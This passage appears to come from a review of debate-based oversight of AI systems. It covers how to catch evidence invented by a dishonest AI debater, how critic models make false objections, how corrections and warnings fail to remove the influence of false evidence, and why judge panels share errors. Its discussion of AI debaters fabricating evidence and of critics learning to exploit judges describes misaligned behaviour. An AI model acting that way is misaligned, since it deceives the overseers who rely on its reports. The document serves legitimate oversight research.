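| Simulated consequences | Caught only if the simulation uses independent figures | Caught only if the simulation uses independent figures | May be caught if the simulation includes older patients |

An independently obtained report provides most of the protection against both forgeries, and a program can compare the evidence with it before the judge sees anything. An opposing debater helps most in the last column, where every figure is true. It therefore makes sense to run the matching program first and save the debaters' limited space for arguing about what the genuine evidence means.

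### When the objection is the fabrication

Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that AI critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for code written by models. But AI critics can invent flaws, so an opponent who can expose false evidence can also attack true evidence.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured both effects with model judges. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or an abstract reasoning puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In the consultancies, the judge heard only from the proposer. In the debates, it also heard from a critic, which responded by agreeing or disagreeing with the answer. Unlike the debaters in most of the human experiments, the critic could choose its side.

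The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points | False objections, as a share of all answers | Share of the critic's objections that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Reasoning | 14.0 | 0.8% | 3% |
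| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Reasoning | 15.7 | 1.7% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions | 3.5% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 3.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 10.7% | 33% |

Overall, a capable critic did more good than harm. In the three pairings where debate helped, it reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and had little effect on the rate at which they rejected correct ones. In every pairing, critics missed real flaws more often than they raised false objections.

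Elasky and colleagues call the false objections fabricated, but their rates count every disagreement with a correct answer, including honest mistakes. The two rates for the reasoning puzzles, 0.8% and 1.7%, come from only three false objections in about 240 answers. Different models worked on the puzzles and the programming tasks, so the higher rates in programming may partly reflect differences between the models. Elasky and colleagues think the task itself also matters, because a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples, while a false account of what a program does can look convincing to anyone who doesn't run it.

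One critic worked through a correct program by hand, skipped a line that updated a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the mistake. In a reasoning puzzle, another critic misread one square of the proposer's grid and kept its objection even after the proposer quoted the row again. Letting the proposer reply does not fix this kind of error unless the judge checks who is correct. Judges did about as well after a single critique as after a full debate with rebuttals.

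Some judges checked less when a critic was present. The researchers had another model review samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. gpt-oss-20B had done so in 67–82% of the verdicts without a critic, but only 16–31% of those with one. No person validated the reviewer's labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop is large. Anyone adding a critic to a protocol should measure whether the judges start relying on it instead of checking for themselves.

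The instructions allowed judges to reject a program only if they gave a specific input on which it failed and traced the wrong output. This is a sensible rule, but a judge can invent a trace too. One judge rejected a correct program, which both debaters had described correctly, because of a bug that the preceding line of code already prevented. Running the program on the disputed input would have settled the matter, just as searching the report settles a dispute about a quotation.

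False alarms become a larger share of objections as the proposer improves. In the published results, the critic in the Qwen3.5-122B pairing objected to about 73% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the proposer were right 95% of the time, the critic would raise about 36 justified objections and 45 false ones per 1,000 answers, so a judge who accepted every objection would be wrong about more of them than right. This assumes that the critic's error rates stay the same, which they may not, since a better proposer's remaining mistakes could be harder to spot.

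Elasky and colleagues regard wrongful acceptance as the worse error in training, because it rewards flawed reasoning, while wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. This ranking holds while false objections are rare. Critics rewarded for winning can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, as happened when Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques. A designer can discourage this by letting critics agree, as in this experiment, and by giving an objection no credit until someone confirms it.

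Quotation matching can also reject an honest quotation because of a spelling correction, a translation or a word broken across two lines. These false alarms seem to do little harm. In the error analysis by Khan and colleagues, an honest debater's unverified quotations contributed to none of the wrong verdicts in debates and 3% of those in consultancies. A rejected quotation is easy to correct and resubmit, unlike a false objection about a program's behaviour.

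### Evidence with no original to compare it with

These checks are easiest when a trusted document already exists. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, they write, a debater on the wrong side could invent another version of the story. This is a serious limitation for new research. If an AI runs an experiment and reports the result, or shows the judge a new video, there may be no earlier version to search. Even when a trial report exists, a search can confirm that a table appears in it, but not that the report accurately describes what happened to the patients.

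A *provenance record* can partly fill this gap by showing where a file came from and who has changed it. When a camera or laboratory instrument saves a file, it can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents and sign it with a secret key. Anyone can later recalculate the hash and check the signature. If someone has changed even one number or pixel, the hash will no longer match. Editing software can add its own signed entry for each change, so the judge can distinguish a cropped video from one with an added object.

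Such a record shows that a file hasn't changed since a particular device signed it, but not that its contents are true. A genuine camera can film a staged scene, and a researcher can type false results into a database before they are signed. A missing record doesn't prove forgery either, since older recordings never had one and ordinary copying can remove it. A rule that disregarded unsigned evidence would therefore exclude a lot of genuine material.

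Provenance should help more with experiments that an AI runs on a developer's computers. The system can record each run's program, data and output, and store the record where the AI can't edit it. Any output the AI invented in its report would then contradict the log. The AI could still choose a misleading experiment or leave out the runs that went badly, so the opponent should be able to see the whole log.

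The strongest check on new data is to produce some of it again. Michael and colleagues suggest that debates on unsettled scientific questions might propose real experiments for judges to carry out. Repeating everything would usually cost too much, but a judge can choose results at random. If a fraction *f* of a large set of results is false and the judge repeats *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false result is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ, assuming that a repeat always exposes a false result. With 10% of the results false, 20 repeats would find at least one 88% of the time. With 1% false, the chance drops to 18%. Random repetition is a good defence against widespread fabrication but a poor one against a single altered result that the conclusion depends on. To catch such a result, the judge should repeat the results that matter most to the verdict and let the opponent choose some of them.

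## Warning judges and correcting false evidence they have seen

Some fabrications will get past every check. A judge may read the invented 11% table, later accept that the trial report contains no such table, and still be influenced by it. Psychologists call it *continued influence* when false information still affects a person's reasoning after someone has corrected it or flagged it as false.

### The warehouse fire

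The best-known experiment on continued influence comes from a 1994 paper by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, who adapted a story from a 1988 study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, had already described it in a shorter report. They divided 64 students into three groups:

1. Everyone read a booklet of 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse, one to a page, without turning back.
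2. For two of the groups, the fifth message placed cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders in a closet. For the control group, it described the closet as empty.
3. One group read a correction in the very next message, and another read it in the twelfth. The closet had in fact been empty before the fire.
4. Other messages described features of the fire, such as explosions and toxic fumes, that paint and gas would explain.
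5. The students wrote down what they remembered, did an unrelated task for ten minutes, and answered 20 questions about the fire. Ten asked for facts and ten asked for inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions. Two final questions asked whether they had noticed a correction.

Students who read the late correction gave an average of 3.5 answers that fitted carelessly stored paint and gas. Those who read the immediate correction gave 4.0, and the control group gave 1.3. Yet everyone in the late-correction group and 91% of the immediate-correction group recalled the correction. Excluding the few who didn't recall it didn't change the pattern.

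The immediate correction gave students almost no time to draw conclusions from the false message, but it worked no better than the late one. Johnson and Seifert concluded that people can use false information in new inferences even after learning that it is false. A judge might therefore answer "no" when asked whether the 11% table is genuine, but still rely on it when assessing the drug. Asking judges only to confirm that they have read a correction would not detect this.

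Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers and multiple-choice questions, and found the same effect. They also describe a less clear result from Connor Desai and Reimers, whose control group read only the correction, which denied that the closet had contained paint and gas cylinders. This group mentioned paint and gas as often as people who had read the false message before the correction. Either the correction worked fully for those who had read the false message, or the denial alone was enough to make people think of paint and gas.

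### Why a correction can fail

One explanation is that a correction removes the cause of an event without supplying another. The gas cylinders explained the explosions, and without them the reader has no cause for the fire. Johnson and Seifert (1993) tested this in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*. In the first experiment, some students read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Although 80% of them remembered this, they gave an average of only 1.13 answers involving such materials, compared with 3.40 from students who read that the materials were in the closet and then read a correction. Students who read no correction gave 3.88. Mentioning the materials therefore had little effect unless they could explain the fire.

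In the second experiment, some students also read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags, which suggested arson. They gave 2.60 answers involving the paint and gas, compared with 4.14 from students who learned only that the closet was empty. Students who read about the rags, but never about paint in the closet, gave 2.10. A replacement explanation therefore removed most of the effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* reports newer evidence for the related idea that people fail to update their mental model of the event.

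*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes a rival account, in which the false claim and its correction compete in memory. In this account, continued influence occurs when a person retrieves the claim but not the correction. The high recall of the correction in the 1992 experiment does not rule this out, because the questions about the correction were direct and came last. A student could have answered them correctly without having thought of the correction while explaining the explosions.

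A third explanation is that hearing a claim makes it familiar, so it comes to mind more easily and perhaps feels more true. Students remembered the stock of the shop across the street without using it, which is evidence against a simple version of this explanation. But students still mentioned the paint and gas 3.25 times on average after reading the arson explanation, compared with 3.47 when they had read no correction and 0.29 when they had never read about these materials. Familiarity may therefore bring a claim to mind without making people rely on it.

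People may also have good reason to distrust a correction. In the warehouse story, the same police investigator passed on both reports about the closet. The thick, oily smoke and explosions also fit paint and gas better than paper and envelopes, so a careful reader might decide the second report was the mistaken one. According to *Vaccination against misinformation*, people tend to believe misinformation more than corrections, whatever the correction's source. A debate judge has further reason to doubt a correction from an opponent, because the opponent has a stake in the verdict.

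More than one of these explanations may be right, and they suggest different remedies. Genuine figures fill the gap left by the false ones, and a reminder at the time of the verdict helps the judge recall the correction. Hiding the false table keeps it from becoming more familiar, and letting the judge open the trial report reduces the need to trust anyone. A protocol can include all four remedies with little extra effort.

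### Measuring what remains

*Residual influence* is the share of a false item's original effect that remains after a warning or correction. Measuring it takes three groups, which *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given* correction describes as the standard design. One group never sees the false item, one sees it uncorrected, and one sees it with a correction. If their average answers are *B*, *U* and *C*, the residual influence is

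*R* = (*C* − *B*) / (*U* − *B*).

A value of 0 means the correction removed the whole effect, and 1 means it removed none of it. A negative value means people overcorrected. In the first 1993 experiment, with the shop group as the baseline, *R* was (3.40 − 1.13) / (3.88 − 1.13), or about 83%. The 1992 experiment had no uncorrected group, so it shows that some influence remained but not how much the correction removed.

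### A confession flagged as a deepfake

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered video that appears to show someone saying or doing something they never did. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people can ignore a deepfake they have been warned about in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the first two experiments, the deepfake showed a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Before watching it, some people read that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

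The first experiment, with 175 people, had only two groups. Those who saw the flagged deepfake gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. When asked to explain their ratings, 53% of the warned group said Carter was guilty because of what was in the video.

The second experiment divided 275 people into seven groups. It added people who received no warning, people who received only a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and people who saw a genuine recording with an actor playing Carter. The control group's average was −0.29.

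| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Genuine recording | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points, from −0.29 to 2.14. With the specific warning, it still raised the rating by 0.91 points, from −0.29 to 0.62, or about 37% of the effect without a warning.

That figure is imprecise because the groups had only 34 to 48 people. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.6 for the 0.91-point difference. Even if the full effect were exactly 2.43 points, the residual influence could be from about 9% to 66% of that effect.

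Distrust of the warning explains only part of the deepfake's remaining influence. In the second experiment, 47 people who received one of the two warnings agreed that the deepfake was fake. Their average guilt rating was still 0.43, significantly above the control group's, and 45% of them relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. Many people also seemed to trust what they saw in the video more than the warning. Of those who received the specific warning and recognised the deepfake, 71% mentioned features of the video, such as visual defects, and 43% mentioned the warning.

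The third experiment replaced Carter with a vegan influencer who appeared to confess to eating meat. Among its 223 participants, 56% of those warned about the deepfake still relied on it to conclude that the confession was true, compared with 88% of those who saw it without a warning. The experiment had no control group, so it can't measure the deepfake's residual influence.

Clark and Lewandowsky note that participants were judging a fictional person in a fictional deepfake, so some may have treated the confession as part of the story they had to assess. The researchers found no sign of this in people's written explanations, but they can't rule it out. If it did happen, 37% is too high for a judge considering a real question. The warning in these experiments also came before the video, while a debate judge will often learn about a fabrication afterwards.

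### Discrediting the witness

Warnings might work better if people also had a reason to distrust the person in the video. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run. All but a control group then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. Some first read a warning that the clip had been flagged as a deepfake and was likely false.

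In both experiments the warning helped, but people who received it still rated the politician as guiltier than the control group did. In the first experiment, the researchers gave the witness either a British or an Indian accent. The British participants found the British accent less credible, contrary to what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that people notice flaws in an artificial voice more easily when its accent is familiar.

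In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The fraud convictions lowered guilt ratings, but the warning reduced ratings by less for the discredited witness than for the respected one, perhaps because she had less influence to lose. With both the warning and the discrediting, about half of the original effect remained.

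Spearing and colleagues think this may be because the participants had no other suspect. Rejecting the accusation left them with no account of who was driving, and attacking the witness does not provide one.

Attacking a source can still work despite this result. The source attacked in this experiment was a fictional person, whereas the judge in a debate would learn that a debater had invented evidence. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) found in *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* that pointing out a source's conflict of interest or poor track record reduced people's reliance on its false claim.

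### A warning before and a correction after

A combination of measures did much better in an earlier study. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) asked people to read a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. For the second experiment, with 620 people, ChatGPT wrote seven arguments supported by invented experts, statistics and quotations. One cited a fictitious professor's finding that tax incentives had increased innovation by 30%. A dishonest AI debater might write similar arguments.

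Some participants read a 301-word passage before the article on how AI systems invent evidence and how people use them to mislead. Others read a 77-word correction after the article. The correction said that fact-checkers had found the article's evidence largely incorrect, and it outlined the main criticisms of the theory. A third group read both the passage and the correction. Everyone then rated statements about the economy.

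The advance warning lowered people's trust in AI but did not significantly reduce their reliance on the article. The correction did reduce that reliance, by a modest 0.36 standard deviations. Using both reduced it significantly more than either alone, and people who received both no longer differed significantly from people who had never read the misleading arguments.

The evidence is weak for the researchers' claim that this eliminated the article's influence. Their Bayes factor of 2.11 means the data were only about twice as likely if no effect remained as if some did. Because the groups were of similar size, the test statistics also suggest, as a rough best estimate, that 24% of the effect remained after both measures, with a range from nothing to more than half.

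Calculating residual influence for each experiment gives the following estimates.

| Experiment | What people received | Residual influence |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Seifert, 1993, first experiment | Correction only | 83% |
| Johnson and Seifert, 1993, second experiment | Correction only | 92% |
| Johnson and Seifert, 1993, second experiment | Correction and evidence of arson | 23% |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, second experiment | Specific warning beforehand | 37% |
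| Spearing and colleagues, 2026, second experiment | Warning beforehand and discredited witness | About 50% |
| Spearing and colleagues, 2025, second experiment | Warning beforehand | 70% |
| Spearing and colleagues, 2025, second experiment | Correction afterwards | 57% |
| Spearing and colleagues, 2025, second experiment | Both | 24% |

The figures for the second warehouse experiment use an imperfect baseline, the students who read only about the arson. The experiments also measured different things, so comparing rows from the same experiment is safer. In both experiments that allow a comparison, the residual was smallest when people learned that the claim was false and also received either another explanation or an earlier account of how such claims arise.

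An advance warning about AI seems to work only when paired with a specific correction. The researchers also tested the line that appeared under ChatGPT's answers, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info," and found no detectable effect. A similar notice on the judge's screen would be easy to add, but a designer shouldn't rely on it for protection.

### What larger collections of studies found

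*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) pooled 65 tests of corrections. Corrections had a moderate effect on belief in misinformation (a correlation of 0.35, where 0 means no effect). The effect was 0.48 for misinformation researchers made up for the experiment but only 0.14 for real-world misinformation. Rebuttals after the false claim (0.38) worked better than warnings before it (0.16). Appeals to coherence worked best (0.55), which fits the idea that people need an account that makes sense without the false claim.

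*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) measured how much misinformation still influences people after it has been corrected. Across 32 studies with 6,527 people, the remaining effect was tiny, with a barely significant correlation of 0.05 in absolute value. This correlation isn't directly comparable to residual influences of 37% or 83%, because it compares the remaining effect with the ordinary variation between people, while the percentages compare it with the effect the claim had before the correction.

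An average can also hide opposite results. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, people read false claims about a hospital and then a correction. On average, the claims had almost no remaining effect on their impression of the hospital (−0.01). But the impression of people who had read negative claims was still 0.47 points worse, while that of people who had read positive claims had moved 0.53 points in the opposite direction from the claims. *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) argues more generally that nobody should take such averages at face value, partly because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies.

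Researchers still disagree about whether corrections work on average for scientific claims, the kind closest to the drug trial. Butler and colleagues argue that they do. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend their own meta-analysis, which combined several kinds of experiment, including studies of debunking and of continued influence. A designer can't settle this dispute and would do better to measure how much false evidence still influences judges after a correction, using the protocol's own judges and evidence.

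Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, or when time had passed before the correction. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim. A debate protocol could therefore require the debater who showed the invented table to withdraw it in front of the judge. Nobody has tested this with AI debaters, but the judge would no longer have to worry that the opponent is lying about the table.

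### How long corrections last, and whether they backfire

Corrections can lose their effect over time. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested corrections that people read without first seeing the false claim in the experiment. After a week, these corrections no longer reduced people's reliance on misinformation. If a judge reads the correction about the invented table a week before ruling, the protocol should have the judge reread it before the verdict, and again if the judge later receives a case about the same drug.

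The effect of the false evidence can fade too. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed over 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands either a genuine political speech or a deepfake of a politician making extreme statements. A fact-check made people less likely to believe the deepfake but did not repair the politician's reputation. Most of the damage was gone by the end of the week, however. If a judge's improved opinion of the drug faded as slowly, it could still affect several verdicts.

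Later work has mostly failed to find the *backfire effect* that researchers once feared, in which a correction strengthens the false belief, perhaps by repeating it. In the experiments on standalone corrections, belief in a false claim did not generally increase, even when the correction was what introduced people to the claim. There were tentative signs of a backfire among people who were sceptical of the corrections. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* found that a correction worked better when it explicitly reminded people of the original claim. A judge who has seen the invented table should therefore get a correction that clearly identifies it, including the 11% figure.

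Corrections are most effective when they explain in detail why a claim is wrong, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association. The layout of the correction seems to matter much less, according to *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021).

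The wording of a short label can also help. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI-generated images. Labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. The most effective label, which described the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading, reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. In a debate between AI systems, "AI-generated" applies to every argument on both sides and so gives the judge almost no information, which is why the label should state what is wrong with the item.

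### Telling jurors to disregard evidence

Courts face the same problem when a jury hears evidence that the law doesn't allow it to use. The court usually instructs the jury to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. The inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it supported, and the instruction did not effectively eliminate its impact. According to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, appeals courts still treat the instruction as a sufficient safeguard.

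Excluded evidence is an imperfect comparison for fabricated evidence because courts exclude a lot of evidence that is probably true, such as a real confession that the police obtained illegally. A juror who wants the right verdict has a reason to use it. *Inadmissible testimony, instructions to disregard, and the jury* (Kassin and Sommers, 1997) found that mock jurors followed the instruction to disregard evidence when the evidence was unreliable, but not when the judge excluded it on a technicality.

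This is encouraging for a protocol that exposes invented evidence, because the judge learns that the table is worthless and not just forbidden. The instruction to ignore the table should therefore explain why. But an explanation probably won't remove the whole effect, since many people who recognised Carter's confession as fake still didn't ignore it.

### When suspicion spreads to true evidence

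Telling judges to suspect everything would reduce the harm from fabricated evidence. It would also make them trust genuine evidence less, and an honest debater needs that evidence to win.

In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general warning lowered guilt ratings for the genuine recording from 2.18 to 1.49. Measured against the control group, the warning removed about 28% of the recording's effect. It did not make people significantly more likely to call the video a deepfake. The researchers recommend avoiding general warnings. Spearing and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2026, when people warned about the deepfake also rated the accompanying voiceover as less reliable.

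Warning people that a fake is present doesn't make them good at finding it. Lewis et al. (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, told people that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Just 21.6% selected only the deepfake, and the rest selected at least one genuine video.

A specific warning is similarly harmful when it is wrong. Clark and Lewandowsky told some people that the genuine recording was a deepfake, and the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29. A dishonest debater could exploit this by claiming the real trial results are forged.

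These figures give a rough estimate of how often a flag can be wrong before it does more harm than good. The specific warning lowered belief in the deepfake by 1.52 points and belief in the genuine video by 0.89. If undeserved doubt is as bad as undeserved belief, flagging helps as long as fewer than about 63% of the flagged items are genuine. That threshold is probably too high, because the experiment found no significant difference between the warnings' effects on the two videos. If the effects were equal, the threshold would be 50%. Either threshold is another reason to confirm an accusation before the judge sees it.

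### Withholding, explaining or replacing the judge

The safest choice is to withhold evidence until someone has checked it, because a judge who never sees the invented table doesn't have to disregard it. If a program can search the trial report in seconds, the protocol should run it on every exhibit before the judge sees anything. Checking takes more work when a person has to do it or repeat an experiment, and some evidence has no original to compare it with. For those items, the designer must either exclude evidence that may be true or show evidence that may be false.

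If the judge has already seen the table, the next option is to correct it and supply the true information. Saying only "That table was invented" leaves the judge without any results for the trial. A better correction would state that the report contains no such table, that the real results were 18% on the drug and 19% on placebo, and that the debater made up the 11% figure. It would link to the right page so that the judge could check it without trusting whoever wrote it. The studies using the warehouse fire story suggest that replacing the false information matters most, though the researchers tested this on stories about causes, not on tables of results.

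The third option is to give the case to a fresh judge. This removes the table's direct effect only if the new judge's file leaves out both the table and its correction. The study by Connor Desai and Reimers suggests that denying a claim can introduce it to someone who has never heard it. Removing the table may not be enough, because later speeches may refer to it. With AI debaters, the developer can restart the debate from a transcript saved just before the table appeared. The developer should also keep the first judge's verdict out of the training data.

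Replacing the judge takes a second person's time and has two less obvious drawbacks. A debater who is losing might invent evidence to get a new judge, so the protocol should penalise the fabrication whatever the new judge decides. The new judge also won't know that one side invented evidence, which may be a useful clue about who is right, though not a reliable one, since debaters arguing for the correct answer have occasionally lied too.

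Whether a correction is enough depends on how close the judge was to changing the verdict. Suppose the judge gave the summary a 40% chance of being accurate before seeing the table and 70% afterwards. If a correction leaves 37% of that 30-point rise, the judge ends up at about 51% and still wrongly rules that the summary is accurate. The verdict would be right only if the correction left less than a third of the rise. A judge who began at 15% would have reached 45% after the same rise and ruled correctly even without a correction.

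This calculation is possible only if the protocol records the judge's probability before each new piece of evidence, as Michael and colleagues did after each round of their debates. It also assumes that a correction removes the same share of the effect for every judge, which is unlikely. It can still help a designer decide when to bring in a second judge. An important verdict near the dividing line justifies using a fresh judge. When a developer needs thousands of verdicts for training, discarding the case may take less work.

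## Combining judges and allowing for their errors

A second judge helps only if that judge is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistake. This depends partly on why judges make mistakes.

### Judges who defer to the AI

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and found that, on factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. People did best when they sent no messages. They may simply have asked more about harder questions, so this doesn't show that questioning the model did harm, but it gives no sign that questioning exposed the model's errors.

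Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions, and the model gets 70% right both on those 40 and on the rest. This strategy would produce 82 right answers, more than the model's 70, even though the person accepts all the model's errors on the other 60 questions. As models improve, the person knows better on fewer questions, and the strategy turns into plain deference. The pattern did not appear in questions about long stories that people had no time to finish, which fits this explanation because nobody could have known those answers beforehand.

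In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

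The people with this list were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, not a significant difference. Anyone who had accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have been right 75% of the time. In an earlier experiment with 192 people and an older model, the model alone also got 75%. People who chatted with it got 69%, and those who also read an argument for each answer got 73%.

Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", decided that the AI must be right, and wrote that they could have put the probability at 100%. That conclusion is too strong if the search was unlikely to expose a wrong answer. Suppose a search exposes 20% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. A judge who is 75% confident in an answer and finds nothing against it should become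 only 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or about 79%, confident.

The research helped somewhat, since people moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones. The list of questions may have failed because many of them were poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues also point out that they tested simple protocols with lay judges and did not include a debate with several turns.

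The same habit could easily let an invented table go undetected. A judge who looks up the drug online will probably find nothing about the 11% figure, because the table doesn't exist and nobody has written about it. Looking for the table on the page where it should appear is a much better test, because its absence there is evidence that it was invented.

### Noticing that an argument is manipulative

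Judges might do better if they could tell when a debater was manipulating them. After participants gave their verdicts in the detective-story debates, Liu and colleagues asked them whether either side had argued in a biased way. Only 30% identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the style it had used.

The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other participants. The researchers had manipulated true and false accusations equally often, so a judge unaffected by the manipulation would choose the manipulated side about half the time. Noticing the manipulation therefore seems to have cancelled the advantage it gave, without making people overcorrect.

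However, participants' verdicts may have led them to notice the manipulation, rather than the other way round. They answered the question about bias after choosing a suspect, and someone who has just rejected an argument has a reason to call it biased. Researchers could test this by teaching some judges to recognise these styles and comparing their verdicts with those of untrained judges.

Liu and colleagues also suggest giving judges a checklist, which they say has made different judges' decisions more consistent in legal settings. More consistent decisions are useful but not necessarily more accurate. If every judge followed a checklist that gave tables of results more weight than a debater's claims, all of them would be more likely to accept an invented table.

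### Why a vote may not remove a shared error

The mathematical case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. In the simplest version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, judges choose between two answers by majority vote. If each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a larger panel is more likely to be right, and accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

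Suppose the invented table misleads each judge with probability 0.36. A panel of five reaches the wrong verdict if the table misleads at least three of them. With independent errors, the probability of this is

10(0.36)³(0.64)² + 5(0.36)⁴(0.64) + (0.36)⁵ ≈ 0.25.

Five judges therefore reduce the risk from 36% to 25%. But if the table misleads either all the judges or none of them, the risk stays at 36% however many judges there are.

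Judges can make the same mistakes without conferring. Suppose a third of fabricated items are very convincing and mislead 80% of judges, while the rest mislead 14%. On average, an item still misleads 36% of judges. But a majority of five will accept a convincing item 94% of the time, more often than a single judge would. The panel does much better on the unconvincing items, but its overall risk falls only to 33%.

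| How the errors arise | One judge | Five judges | Eleven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item misleads each judge independently | 36% | 25% | 17% |
| A third of items mislead 80% of judges, the rest 14% | 36% | 33% | 33% |
| Each item misleads all the judges or none | 36% | 36% | 36% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, since some forgeries are more convincing than others. It is also the worst case for training, because a debater rewarded for winning would learn to produce convincing forgeries more often, and a panel would then reward them more reliably than a single judge would.

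*SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, gives a formula for the effect of shared errors. If each of *K* judges is wrong with probability *e*, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *ρ*, the variance of the panel's error rate is

*e*(1 − *e*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*.

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.7 independent judges would, and no number of judges could reduce it more than two independent judges would. In *SLMJury*, the top models shared most of their mistakes, so the best of ten three-model panels was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

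An unreliable panel may also do more harm in training than you would expect from its error rate. In the theoretical model of *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), even slight noise in the judge's feedback can disproportionately reduce the accuracy of what a system learns from debate.

### Votes, confidence and discussion

Carro and colleagues tested several ways of combining the verdicts of human judges who had read debates about little-known technologies. The judges gave their verdicts separately, and the researchers calculated the votes afterwards. Under simple majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighted voting, which gives more confident judges more influence, produced the highest final accuracy, 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate.

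These gains reflect both the debate and the vote, and the vote seems to have contributed little. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so majority voting added about one percentage point and weighted voting about four. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups. If there were 72, weighted voting got only two more groups right than majority voting, and the estimates have a margin of error of about 11 points. If judges' errors were independent, majority voting in groups of three would be right about 67% of the time. That is within the margin of error, so the results can't show whether the errors were independent.

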